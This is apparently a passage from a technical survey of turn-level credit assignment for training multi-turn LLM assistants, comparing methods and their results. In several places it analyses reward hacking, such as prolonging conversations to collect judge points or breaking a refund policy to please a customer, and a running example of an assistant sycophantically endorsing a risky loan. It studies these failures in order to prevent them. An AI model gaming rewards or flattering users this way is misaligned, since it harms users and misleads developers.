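The researchers tested IterPO on six negotiations. They trained a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B over four rounds of 400 conversations each, with an untrained copy playing the other side. It received a reward only at the end, and each turn of delay reduced the reward by 10 per cent. The table gives average discounted returns on new scenarios, using the round that did best in training. Single-turn GRPO had the same set-up as IterPO but counted only the current turn's reward.

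| Negotiation | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | Best other method | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist: selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum: splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal: dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo: sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview: agreeing five terms of a job | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
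| Alliance: agreeing five terms of a project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The other methods included PPO and ArCHer, which trains separate critics for whole replies. IterPO did best in five of the six negotiations. Looking ahead made almost no difference on Craigslist, where the parties settle only a price, but it made a clear difference in Deal or No Deal and Alliance, where they can trade one issue for another. In CaSiNo, IterPO was well behind a method that labels every reply in a successful conversation as good and every reply in a failed one as bad. That method is close to uniform credit, so a learned critic doesn't always do better than simple labeling of this kind.

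IterPO's assistants reached agreements sooner, which the discount rewards, but the final deals also improved in all six negotiations. In Job Interview, the recruiter learned to concede on the issue the candidate was contesting while keeping the other terms fixed. The share of conversations with such concessions rose from 52 to 80 per cent, although training did not reward the tactic directly. The critic had evidently given earlier replies credit for the final deal.

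Later rounds didn't always help. In Alliance, the return on new scenarios was 0.65 at the selected round but 0.51 after the fourth, close to the 0.48 before training. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the best policy so far. A company could identify it by running a controlled trial of each version.

In CaSiNo, IterPO raised the return of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.02 to only 0.06, while labelling whole conversations raised it to 0.23. According to the paper, a model that almost never reaches agreement gives the critic too little to learn from.

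A language model played the other party throughout. IterPO doesn't query it during training, and in principle real users could take its place, but the experiments don't show how well the method works with them.

### Giving the critic information the assistant lacks

A critic is used only during training, so it can be given information that the assistant won't have in use. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic for tasks in which an assistant works with a person to write a program or design a web page. The assistant starts with a vague description and can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated user. Both the simulated user and the critic have access to the finished product. If the assistant asks how to handle an empty list, the critic can check whether the correct program does anything special with one.

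The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. It estimates an advantage for each reply, and training adjusts these estimates until their sum is higher for the better conversation. The estimates come from the probabilities that the critic, itself a language model, gives to the words of the reply:

$$A_\theta(h_t, y_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid h_t, y_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l \mid h_t, y_t^{<l}, c)},$$

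where $c$ is the hidden information, $L$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The critic then ranks 16 possible replies to each logged history. The assistant trains with DPO on pairs made up of one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half, without seeing $c$.

The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter assistant wrote a Python function that passed all ten hidden tests.

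| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the hidden information | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with a separate numerical output | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Removing the hidden information from the critic lowered performance by 9 points, and the results were then worse than those from training on whole conversations with no critic. The critic worked better when it predicted advantages through word probabilities than through a new numerical output. The researchers' explanation is that using word probabilities is similar to how language models originally learn. When they removed the division by $L$, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter and the success rate fell to 3.6 per cent.

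The critic also needed a lot of data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time, against 30.6 per cent for DPO on whole conversations. With 9,000, SWEET-RL succeeded 41.6 per cent of the time, against 30.9 per cent for DPO.

Hidden information can also mislead training. Suppose that in the ask-or-guess example a guess fails only when the user meant something else, and that the critic knows what the user meant. It then gives guessing a Q-value of 1 for 40 per cent of users and 0 for the rest, and asking 0.8 for everyone. The averages, 0.4 and 0.8, are correct. But if training records only which reply ranks higher, and ignores by how much, guessing ranks higher in 40 per cent of cases. If guesses were right 55 per cent of the time, guessing would rank higher in most cases even though asking still led to more successes. Ranking several different guesses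 together may reduce the problem, because only some of them would match the user's meaning.

Many conversations have no finished product to show the critic. In the property fund conversation, a developer could instead tell the critic that the fund can lose money, much as *SPINE* gave its judge the correct position. The critic should then more easily recognise the half-concession at turn 6 as a mistake.

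### Errors in the simulator and errors in the critic

Replay can test a reply that the assistant would almost never give, whereas a critic has to learn about such replies from few or no examples. In 400 conversations like the twenty-turn concession example, about 44 would reach turn 20 with the assistant still going along with the user, and it would decline to endorse the loan in only four or five of them. It might never suggest showing the plan to an independent adviser. Jiang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest having the assistant vary its tone, length and style during data collection. But the logs then come from a different policy, so the simple calculation of returns needs a correction to give the right Q-values.

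Training also favors replies that the critic overrates. Suppose eight candidate replies are equally good, and the critic's errors are random with a typical size of 0.1. The reply with the highest score will be overrated by 0.14 on average. If the errors follow a pattern, for example because the critic overrates confident replies, training will make such replies more common. Deploying the model again can correct this, since the overrated replies then appear in the logs with their real outcomes, but users bear any harm those replies cause. The correction may also come too late for a failure such as a bad loan, which might not show up before the next round of training.

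Replay with a simulated user doesn't expose real people to the assistant's failures, which is a strong reason to use it where those failures could be serious. But its errors persist, because every new round of training uses the same unrealistic user. SWEET-RL has a similar weakness, since its conversations also come from a simulated user. Its histories also come from the untrained assistant, so the trained one may face situations that the critic never ranked.

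A developer with both logs and a simulator can use the logs to check the simulator. The developer starts from logged histories, gives the simulated user the reply that the real user received, and compares simulated and real outcomes separately for each kind of reply. If simulated users succeed 10 percentage points more often than real users after both questions and guesses, replay will still correctly estimate the difference between asking and guessing. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time after a question and real users only 40 per cent, while guesses do equally well with both, the simulator overrates asking by 40 points. Suh and colleagues offer another check, which needs no new human data: testing an assistant with simulators it didn't train on. The assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, just as their gains had failed to carry over to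 people.

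## Splitting one final score among the turns

A critic like IterPO's learns to predict the whole return that follows each reply. *Return decomposition* uses the same records, finished conversations with one score each, but fits turn scores that add up to the conversation's score. This turns one final rating into a label for every turn, but the total does little to determine the individual turn scores.

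### Many splits fit the same total

Let $R(c)$ be the score of conversation $c$, and let $r_\theta(h_t, y_t)$ be the score that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to reply $y_t$. The usual method chooses the parameters by least squares:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\Bigl(R(c) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(h_t, y_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This formula tests only whether the turn scores add up to the final score. If a two-turn conversation has a score of 1, the splits (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly. Choosing between them requires other conversations or assumptions about the scoring model.

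Other conversations often don't determine how to split the score. In the ask-or-guess example, matching the success rates means that guessing scores 0.4, the scores for asking and for using the answer add up to 1, and the scores for asking and for ignoring the answer add up to 0.2. These are three equations with four unknown scores, so infinitely many splits fit.

| Split | Ask | Guess | Use the answer | Ignore the answer |
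|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for asking | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Smallest sum of squared scores | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Q-value first, advantage second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

All three splits have an average squared error of 0.14, which is the variance due to chance. More data from the same assistant and users would not distinguish them.

The split doesn't matter if training credits each reply with its own score plus all later ones, because conversations that begin with a question still average 0.8 in every row. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) calls a task with explicit turn rewards "return-equivalent" to one that gives the same total reward at the end. But if training treats each score as the reply's whole reward, the first row teaches the assistant to guess, the second favors neither guessing nor asking, and only the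 third teaches it to ask.

More varied data can remove the ambiguity and still give the wrong credit. Suppose one user in a hundred leaves as soon as the assistant asks a question, and those conversations fail. The question is the only assistant turn in them, so its score must be 0, and the first row becomes the only split that fits. Asking now scores below guessing, although asking still succeeds 79 per cent of the time.

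RUDDER, a method from 2019, defines credit as a change in the predicted return instead. Zhang gives the formula as

$$c_t = \hat{R}(\text{first } t \text{ turns}) - \hat{R}(\text{first } t-1 \text{ turns}).$$

In the ask-or-guess example, an accurate prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after the question and to 1 after a reply that uses the answer. Each reply gets +0.2, which is its advantage. In general, the change in prediction also includes luck in what the user writes between two replies. The predictor is a kind of critic, so RUDDER depends on its accuracy.

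### Adding the listener's face

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply return decomposition to long conversations. Its data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes each. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

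A single rating says little about any one turn of a half-hour conversation, so the method, GELI, adds a second source of information. An automatic classifier judges whether the listener's face looks positive in response to each turn. If $z_t$ is 1 for a positive face and 0 otherwise, GELI minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(R - \sum_t r_\theta(h_t,y_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z_t - r_\theta(h_t,y_t))^2\bigr],$$

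where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the final rating. The scoring model sees only the text, so it has to learn which words tend to please a listener. To save computation, the researchers estimated each conversation's sum from a random sample of its turns.

They compared GELI with several ways of splitting the rating and with facial expressions alone. The last column below gives the difference in average score between turns met with a positive facial expression and other turns.

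| Method | Squared error in the total | Difference by facial expression |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the average | 245.5 | 0 |
| Uniform split | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| Least squares | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Facial expressions alone | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| GELI | 176.9 | 0.063 |

Least squares predicted the ratings best, with an error 30 per cent below that of always predicting the average. But its turn scores hardly varied, so it had learned to credit every turn almost equally. People who guessed from the text alone whether a remark would please the listener produced a difference of 0.087, so GELI came much closer to human judgement than least squares.

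The researchers then trained Llama 2 with PPO, using the turn score as the reward for a single reply. This is where the choice of split matters. For the evaluation, they recruited 300 crowdworkers, who read a conversation history with replies from several versions of the model and marked which replies met each of eight criteria. The table gives percentages for four of the criteria.

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positivity | Would use again | Sensible |
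|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without this training | 30.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on least squares alone | 21.3 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on facial expressions alone | 22.7 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained with GELI | 39.7 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| The person in the original conversation | 16.0 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

Training on least squares alone made the model worse on all eight criteria, while GELI did best on six. The listener's reactions evidently supplied information that the final rating lacked. But the crowdworkers judged single replies, so the experiment doesn't show that GELI improves whole conversations. The researchers also trained each version only once. The original speakers, whose conversations had produced the final ratings, scored below the untrained model on emotional connection, so the criteria may favour a chatbot's written style over ordinary speech.

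### A language model that divides the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), the successor to GELI, replaces GELI's least-squares fit with a frozen language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt contains the transcript and the listener's final rating, with instructions to divide the rating among the other speaker's remarks as positive, negative or zero scores that add up to it. A second version of the prompt also includes written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and facial expressions. A small text-only model then learns to reproduce the scores and supplies the rewards for PPO.

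In effect, o3-mini labels the turns in hindsight, after seeing the final rating. This avoids the mathematical ambiguity, but the labels then depend on the model's opinion. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. The text-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive score, while the version with descriptions of the listener gave it a clearly negative one. The paper suggests that the listener's behaviour may have signalled discomfort. But the listener rated only the whole conversation, so nobody knows which score was right. A model that has seen a low rating may also find fault with harmless remarks.

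The researchers used the same baselines as before, plus GELI itself, and tested on CANDOR and two other collections of conversations. In one of these, ESConv, people give each other emotional support. The figures are again percentages of replies that met each criterion.

| Training | CANDOR: connection | CANDOR: use again | CANDOR: sensible | ESConv: use again | ESConv: sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
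| None | 20.7 | 16.3 | 94.3 | 17.1 | 92.0 |
| GELI | 27.0 | 23.3 | 87.0 | 31.1 | 92.0 |
| o3-mini, text only | 23.7 | 20.0 | 93.7 | 31.1 | 83.0 |
| o3-mini, text and behaviour | 25.0 | 21.3 | 94.7 | 39.9 | 77.0 |

Neither method is clearly better. In CANDOR, GELI was slightly ahead on connection and reuse, while its successor produced more sensible replies. In ESConv the pattern was roughly the reverse. The successor's main benefit is that nobody has to design a rule for turning facial expressions into scores. Its totals were also much more accurate than GELI's, with a squared error of 24.3 against 176.9, but accurate totals are weak evidence that the split is right, as the ask-or-guess table shows. According to the paper, small changes in the prompt's wording can change the scores significantly.

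### Turn scores learned from outcomes

A more recent method needs neither ratings of turns nor a judge to divide the score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the assistant. The score of a turn is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

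where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. A reply scores well if the second model finds it more probable than the reference does. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the sum of a conversation's scores predicts its outcome, using the same S-shaped formula that reward models use for preferences.

ITPO is return decomposition with a restriction on the scores. Probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't give every reply to a history a positive score. In the ask-or-guess example, this rules out the split that gives 1 for using the answer and 0.2 for ignoring it. ITPO therefore has less freedom than ordinary least squares to move credit between turns.

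The size of these scores fluctuates during training, so Wang and colleagues also propose a normalised version, which divides the actual outcome $R$ in proportion to the exponentials of the scores:

$$\tilde{r}_t = R \cdot \frac{e^{r_t/\eta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{r_j/\eta}}.$$

If two turns score 1 and 0 and $\eta$ is 1, they receive 0.73 and 0.27 in credit for a successful conversation. A very small $\eta$ gives everything to the top-scoring turn, and a very large one divides the outcome equally.

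The normalised version divides success better than failure. When $R$ is 0, every turn gets 0 whatever its score, and when $R$ is 1, every turn gets a positive share, even a mistake that the assistant later repaired. Training can still penalise a turn by comparing its share with shares in other conversations, but the split itself doesn't show which reply caused a failure.

Wang and colleagues tested ITPO on maths tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct simulating the user. They report that it consistently outperformed both training on the final outcome alone and other ways of rewarding turns, including having an AI judge divide the score. The result held with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, which is similar to GRPO. In one tutoring conversation, ITPO ranked the first reply highest from the twentieth training step onwards, which they link to the importance of resolving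 ambiguity early. Scores for individual tokens, including words such as "please", kept changing, but adding them up over a turn removed much of that noise.

### The user's next message as evidence

GELI used a listener's facial expressions because the final rating gave too little information about each turn. In a text conversation, the user's next message can provide similar information. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses that message to train customer-service agents that can look up and change records, with a method called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA).

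A simulated user writes each message together with a private label for what the message does. Confirming something, closing the conversation or supplying information the agent asked for counts as +1. A vague message counts as 0. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing the goal counts as −1. If $f_{k,t}$ is the reaction to turn $t$ of conversation $k$, the turn's credit is

$$A_{k,t} = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)} + \lambda\,\frac{f_{k,t} - \text{mean}(f_t)}{\text{sd}(f_t)}.$$

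The first term compares the outcome with the outcomes of other attempts at the same task. The second compares the reaction with reactions at the same turn in those attempts, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Each turn's reaction credit depends only on the next reaction, so a complaint at turn 9 doesn't affect the reaction credit of turn 3.

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with training that used only the first term, over three runs for each of two model sizes. FACA raised the average success rate across nine test domains from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Two telecommunications domains, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning, account for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and nearly all of the larger model's. In one of them, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3 to 83.6 per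 cent.

The researchers attribute this to what users can see. In the telecommunications tasks, the user carries out steps on a phone and often reports in the next message whether the last instruction worked. In other tasks, the user may not notice whether the agent changed a database correctly.

They also ran controls with the smaller model, though only once each. Training on correctly matched reactions gave an average success rate of 39.4 per cent, compared with 34.7 for training on outcomes alone. The rate was 33.9 per cent when they shifted the reactions by one turn, 32.7 when they randomised them and 15.1 when they reversed their sign. The benefit therefore came from the content and timing of the reactions, not just from giving turns different credit.

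Reactions can also supply a signal when outcomes don't. At both model sizes, roughly a third of the groups of attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so comparing outcomes within these groups assigned no credit. However, the private labels are a limitation because real users don't attach them to their messages, and the researchers haven't yet shown that a program could recover them from the text.

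### Changes in a simulated user's mood

*EIBench* describes the simulated user's emotional state with two numbers, negative emotion $e_t$ and relationship $b_t$, each from 0 to 100. The reward for a turn is the average improvement in the two,

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e_{t-1}-e_t}{100} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{b_t-b_{t-1}}{100},$$

and the turn's credit is

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,(m_t - \bar{m}).$$

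Here $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole conversation, $\bar{m}$ is the conversation's average turn reward, and $\alpha$ is 15. Subtracting the average makes the extra credits add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's total credit.

The final score runs from −100 for a clear failure, through 0 for no change, to +100 for a realistic success. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, but only to −4.9 without the turn rewards and to +10.0 without subtracting the average. When another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played the user, training still raised the score from −23.7 to +16.6. The turn rewards clearly helped with the task as measured by the simulators.

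The results are less reassuring for scenes in which the user presses the assistant to cross a boundary. All 15 models in the original comparison scored below zero in these scenes. The training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −21.4 to +0.2. In one case, a customer demanded a refund 35 days after a purchase, although the policy allowed refunds only within 14 days. The untrained model repeated the policy, while the trained one asked what had gone wrong and offered account credit and a request to fix the product. The paper treats this as a solution within the policy. But the reward formulas include only the user's emotion and relationship with the assistant, so an assistant that broke the policy to calm the customer could score just as well.

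### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for single turns can change what the assistant should do to get the highest total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this can't happen. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each history, and add the following reward after each turn:

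$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t).$$

With no discounting and a potential of 0 after the conversation ends, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = -\Phi(h_1).$$

Every conversation with the same opening gets the same extra amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The Q-values of all replies to a history shift by the same amount, which leaves their advantages unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds with discounting too, and that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

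Suppose a judge in the ask-or-guess example deducts 0.7 from every clarifying question because it looks incomplete. Asking and then using the answer now earns at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, less than the 0.4 from guessing, so the best policy changes from asking to guessing. A potential-based version would have to give the 0.7 back at the next turn, so asking would remain the better choice.

Potentials can also make credit arrive sooner. If the potential is the value of the history, each reply earns its advantage on average, so asking earns +0.2 immediately. The developer needs to know the values to do this, but using poor estimates wouldn't change the best policy.

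Scores from a judge usually lack this guarantee because the judge rates each reply separately and never subtracts the points later. A judge who gives 0.1 for every warm reply adds 0.5 to a five-turn conversation and 2 to a twenty-turn one, so the assistant can raise its total by prolonging the conversation. A split that adds up exactly to the original outcome is also safe, because it leaves every total unchanged. But GELI's scores add up only approximately, and its successor merely prompts o3-mini to make the scores add up.

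Both guarantees also hold only if training counts later rewards. If a reply is credited with only its own share of the split, or only its own change in potential, later turns can't cancel what it gained. *MICA* counts later rewards in one part of its credit but not in the other. FACA counts only the next reaction, and Zhao and colleagues state that FACA isn't potential-based.

*EIBench* has a similar form, because its turn reward is the change in $(b_t - e_t)/200$. But the final value of that quantity varies between conversations, so the changes add up to a reward for the user's final mood. Subtracting the conversation's average turn reward removes this total, but each turn still gets credit only for the change in mood at that turn.

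### Checking a split against replay

Splitting a score among the turns implies that some replies mattered more than others, and replaying the conversation from those replies could test this. Zhang argues that scores from judges, critics and probability ratios remain proxies for causal credit until someone calibrates them against such replays.

The main evidence for these methods takes other forms. Lee and colleagues compared turn scores with facial expressions, and Wang and colleagues compared them with human judgements of which turns mattered. The controls by Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence because they show that the reactions have to be matched to the right turns. Even so, if an assistant improves after training, that shows only that the scores were useful on average, and they could still be badly wrong for particular kinds of reply.

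Anyone who already trains with a simulated user would have enough compute for a basic check. A researcher could choose 50 turns, pick two different replies for each, replay the conversation 40 times from each reply, and compare the differences in outcome with the differences in score. At the noise level of the ask-or-guess example, each estimate would have a typical error of 0.1. With conversations of up to eight turns, as in *EIBench*, this would take at most 32,000 calls to the simulator, about an eighth of the number *EIBench* used to train its 8-billion-parameter model. The check should include cases where the user's immediate reaction is likely to differ from the eventual outcome.

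### When the user likes the mistake

The twenty-turn concession example is such a case. The user may welcome the half-concession at turn 6, but the return depends only on whether the assistant endorses the loan at turn 20.

Least squares can fit this return perfectly by giving −1 to the endorsement, 0 to every other reply, and adding a constant of 1. The advantages from the earlier table, which put −0.3 on the half-concession and only −0.1 on the endorsement, also fit perfectly with a constant of 0.9. Both splits would fit more conversations of the same kind equally well. The first is probably easier for a scoring model to learn, because the endorsement is the one reply that always accompanies the failure. Training on that split alone would teach the assistant to refuse at the last moment but would do nothing about turn 6. A language model asked to divide the blame might well choose the first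 split too, and a human reader probably would.

Normalised ITPO gives all twenty replies a score of 0 because the conversation failed. It can still learn from other conversations, since holding firm at turn 6 succeeds more often than half-conceding. If it gives every turn an equal share, it is no more precise than uniform credit.

Methods that use the user's reactions can push in the wrong direction. Suppose the user thanks the assistant for the half-concession, but answers a firm reply with one last complaint before dropping the idea. FACA counts the thanks as +1 and the complaint as −1. With the probabilities in the example and a very large group of conversations, the average credits at turn 6 are:

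| Source of credit | Hold firm | Half-concede |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| User's next message | −0.29 | +0.87 |
| Total | +0.04 | −0.13 |

The correct reply still gets more credit, but the user's reactions have cancelled most of the difference. With groups of eight conversations, the order reverses, and half-conceding gets +0.06 while holding firm gets −0.02. This happens because all eight conversations end safely in 43 per cent of these groups. The outcomes then provide no credit, but the user's thanks still reward any half-concession from which the assistant later recovered.

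*EIBench* would do worse in this case because its outcome is also the user's mood, so the concession would raise the turn reward and, if the user stayed pleased, the final score. The same applies to GELI and its successor if this user gives the final rating, since a happy user may rate the conversation highly. OpenAI suspected a similar weakness in thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o rollback. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of reactions for a similar reason. They cite *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained on real users' reactions and found that too much optimisation led to reward hacking, meaning higher scores without better behaviour.

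A customer who says that the phone still has no signal is reporting a fact the agent needs, but the user who thanks the assistant for agreeing about the fund has learned nothing about whether the fund can lose money. A developer could therefore give credit only for reactions that report something the user has observed, and ignore approval and annoyance. In the property fund conversation, no reaction before the loan would then count, so the credit for turn 6 would have to come from the outcome.

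## Discounted and hierarchical rewards

The assistant endorses the property fund loan at turn 20, which its partial concession 14 turns earlier made likely. The blame assigned to that earlier reply depends partly on the discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks a reward for every turn of delay.

### How quickly a discount hides a late harm

A reward that arrives $k$ turns after a reply adds $\gamma^k$ times its size to that reply's return. In the return for turn 6, a harm at turn 20 counts for 87 per cent of its size with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, 23 per cent with 0.9 and 0.006 per cent with 0.5.

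Suppose the developer scores an endorsement of the loan as −1 and everything else as 0. Without discounting, this gives the same advantages as before, because every return is simply 1 lower. With discounting, the three most important replies get these advantages:

| Reply | $\gamma$ = 1 | $\gamma$ = 0.99 | $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\gamma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 6: half-concedes | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.00002 |
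| Turn 15: doesn't object to the loan | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.18 | −0.009 |
| Turn 20: endorses the plan | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Once the discount factor falls below about 0.92, the endorsement gets more blame than the half-concession.

If the harm is the only reward, holding firm at turn 6 still scores better than half-conceding, though the gap shrinks as $\gamma$ falls. A small immediate reward can reverse the order, for example if the user gives the half-concession a thumbs-up and the developer counts this as +0.1. Half-conceding adds 0.4 to the probability of harm, so it scores worse without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the added expected harm counts for only 0.09, so half-conceding scores better. This reversal is especially likely when harm is slow, because the user's approval usually comes in the next message.

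A discount gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas CollabLLM's look-ahead window excludes everything after its last turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward's weight halves about every seven turns, compared with every 69 turns for a factor of 0.99.

### Discounting by turn and by token

A developer can also apply the discount to every token instead of every turn, which gives the same discount factor a much stronger effect. If each reply has 200 tokens, the assistant writes 2,800 tokens between turns 6 and 20. A discount factor of 0.999 per token would reduce the harm to 6 per cent of its size, and 0.99 would leave less than a trillionth. To match a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the developer would need about 0.99995 per token.

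Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Turn-PPO* that the discount factor has to stay at 1 when each token is a separate step. Even a tiny reduction leaves the early tokens of a long run with almost no credit for the final reward, and training diverges. When each turn is a step, they can safely use values such as 0.99.

Discounting by token also makes later rewards smaller whenever a reply is longer, even if the extra words are useful. Discounting by turn applies the same discount for a one-line reply as for a full page. Neither method accounts for elapsed time, so if the developer records the outcome at the end of the conversation, a loss the user suffers ten years later gets the same discount as one suffered the next day.

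### Why developers discount anyway

Some outcomes are worth less when they come later. A customer who gets a booking in three turns is better off than one who gets it in twelve, and IterPO's negotiation tests cut the reward by 10 per cent per turn to favour quick agreements. This reasoning doesn't apply to the property fund, where the user loses the same amount of money whether the assistant endorses the loan at turn 8 or turn 20.

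Late outcomes may also be less likely to happen, because users leave. If one user in ten left after every turn, only 23 per cent of conversations that reached turn 6 would reach turn 20, and a discount factor of 0.9 would weight a harm at turn 20 correctly. But if the training conversations already include users who leave, they contain fewer late harms, and discounting those harms would count the departures twice.

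Developers also use discounting purely to reduce noise. If the earlier example had twenty unrelated questions instead of three, a discount factor of 0.9 would cut the variance of the first reply's return from 5 to about 1.3 and lose nothing, since the first answer doesn't affect the others.

Discounting biases the estimates wherever early replies do affect later rewards. In the property fund conversation, the estimated advantage of the half-concession would settle at −0.07 instead of −0.3 as more data was collected. The estimate wouldn't be more precise relative to its size either, because when the only reward comes at the end, discounting shrinks the noise at turn 6 in the same proportion as the effect.

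The case for discounting is stronger when a critic supplies the credit. IterPO's error bound allows ten times as much loss from the same mistakes with a discount factor of 0.99 as with 0.9. A developer who trains an assistant for short, separate requests may reasonably accept the bias, but should still test the assistant on undiscounted outcomes, because a discounted score would hide the same late harms. For slow harms, keeping $\gamma$ close to 1 and collecting more conversations is safer, as is penalising agreement with the false belief when it happens, as with a short look-ahead window.

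### How DMPO weights turns

DMPO, the method for training on pairs of whole conversations, uses a discount factor in a different way. With turns numbered from 1, as in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, the weight of turn $t$ in a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$w_t = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The weight comes from DMPO's penalty, which depends on how often a policy reaches each combination of history and reply. To reach the tenth turn of a particular conversation, the policy must first produce the nine earlier replies. The first reply therefore appears in the calculation for every turn, while the last appears only in the calculation for its own turn. Adding up the discounted terms in which a reply appears gives $w_t$.

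| Turn of a twenty-turn conversation | $\gamma$ = 0.99 | $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\gamma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.00006 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.000001 |

Lowering the discount factor therefore shifts DMPO's weight towards the start of the conversation, whereas in a discounted return it shifts credit towards the turns nearest the outcome. At $\gamma = 0$, DMPO trains only the first reply and becomes ordinary DPO. The weights depend only on a turn's position, so in the property fund conversation the half-concession would get far more weight than the endorsement, but the assistant's first correct reply would get the most.

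Shi and colleagues found this weighting useful for training on noisy data. Some of their losing runs ended in repeated actions or meaningless words. On a simulated shopping task, a small discount factor worked best with these noisy runs, and a larger one worked best after they were removed. With the noisy runs, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by up to 2.5 points out of 100, but it lost one by 4.1 points. The best discount factor therefore depends on where the useful differences are, and it should be close to 1 for conversations that go wrong late.

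### One critic for turns, one policy for tokens

In a conversation with twenty assistant replies of 200 tokens each, treating every token as an action means propagating the final reward back through 4,000 steps. Treating each reply as an action reduces this to twenty steps, but there are too many possible replies for any algorithm to compare them all. Hierarchical methods combine the two approaches. A critic estimates the value of whole replies, and training then adjusts the token choices so that the assistant writes replies the critic rates highly.

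Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, developed an early version for language models. ArCHer trains one model to predict Q-values and another to predict values, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(h_t,y_t) - r_t - \gamma \bar V(h_{t+1}))^2\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(h_t) - \bar Q(h_t,y_t))^2\bigr].$$

The bars mark slightly older copies of the models, which keep the targets steady. The difference $Q - V$ estimates the reply's advantage, and every token in the reply receives it as credit. Only the critic needs data from the environment, and it can reuse old conversations. As in IterPO, the policy can then train on new replies to stored histories.

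In the ask-or-guess example, the target for asking would be the value of the next history, 0.8, even in a conversation that later failed. Luck in later turns therefore wouldn't affect the estimate. But the critic's prediction at turn 6 of the property fund conversation would depend on its prediction at turn 7, which would depend on the one at turn 8, and so on. Information about the endorsement has to pass through fourteen predictions, and each one can add an error.

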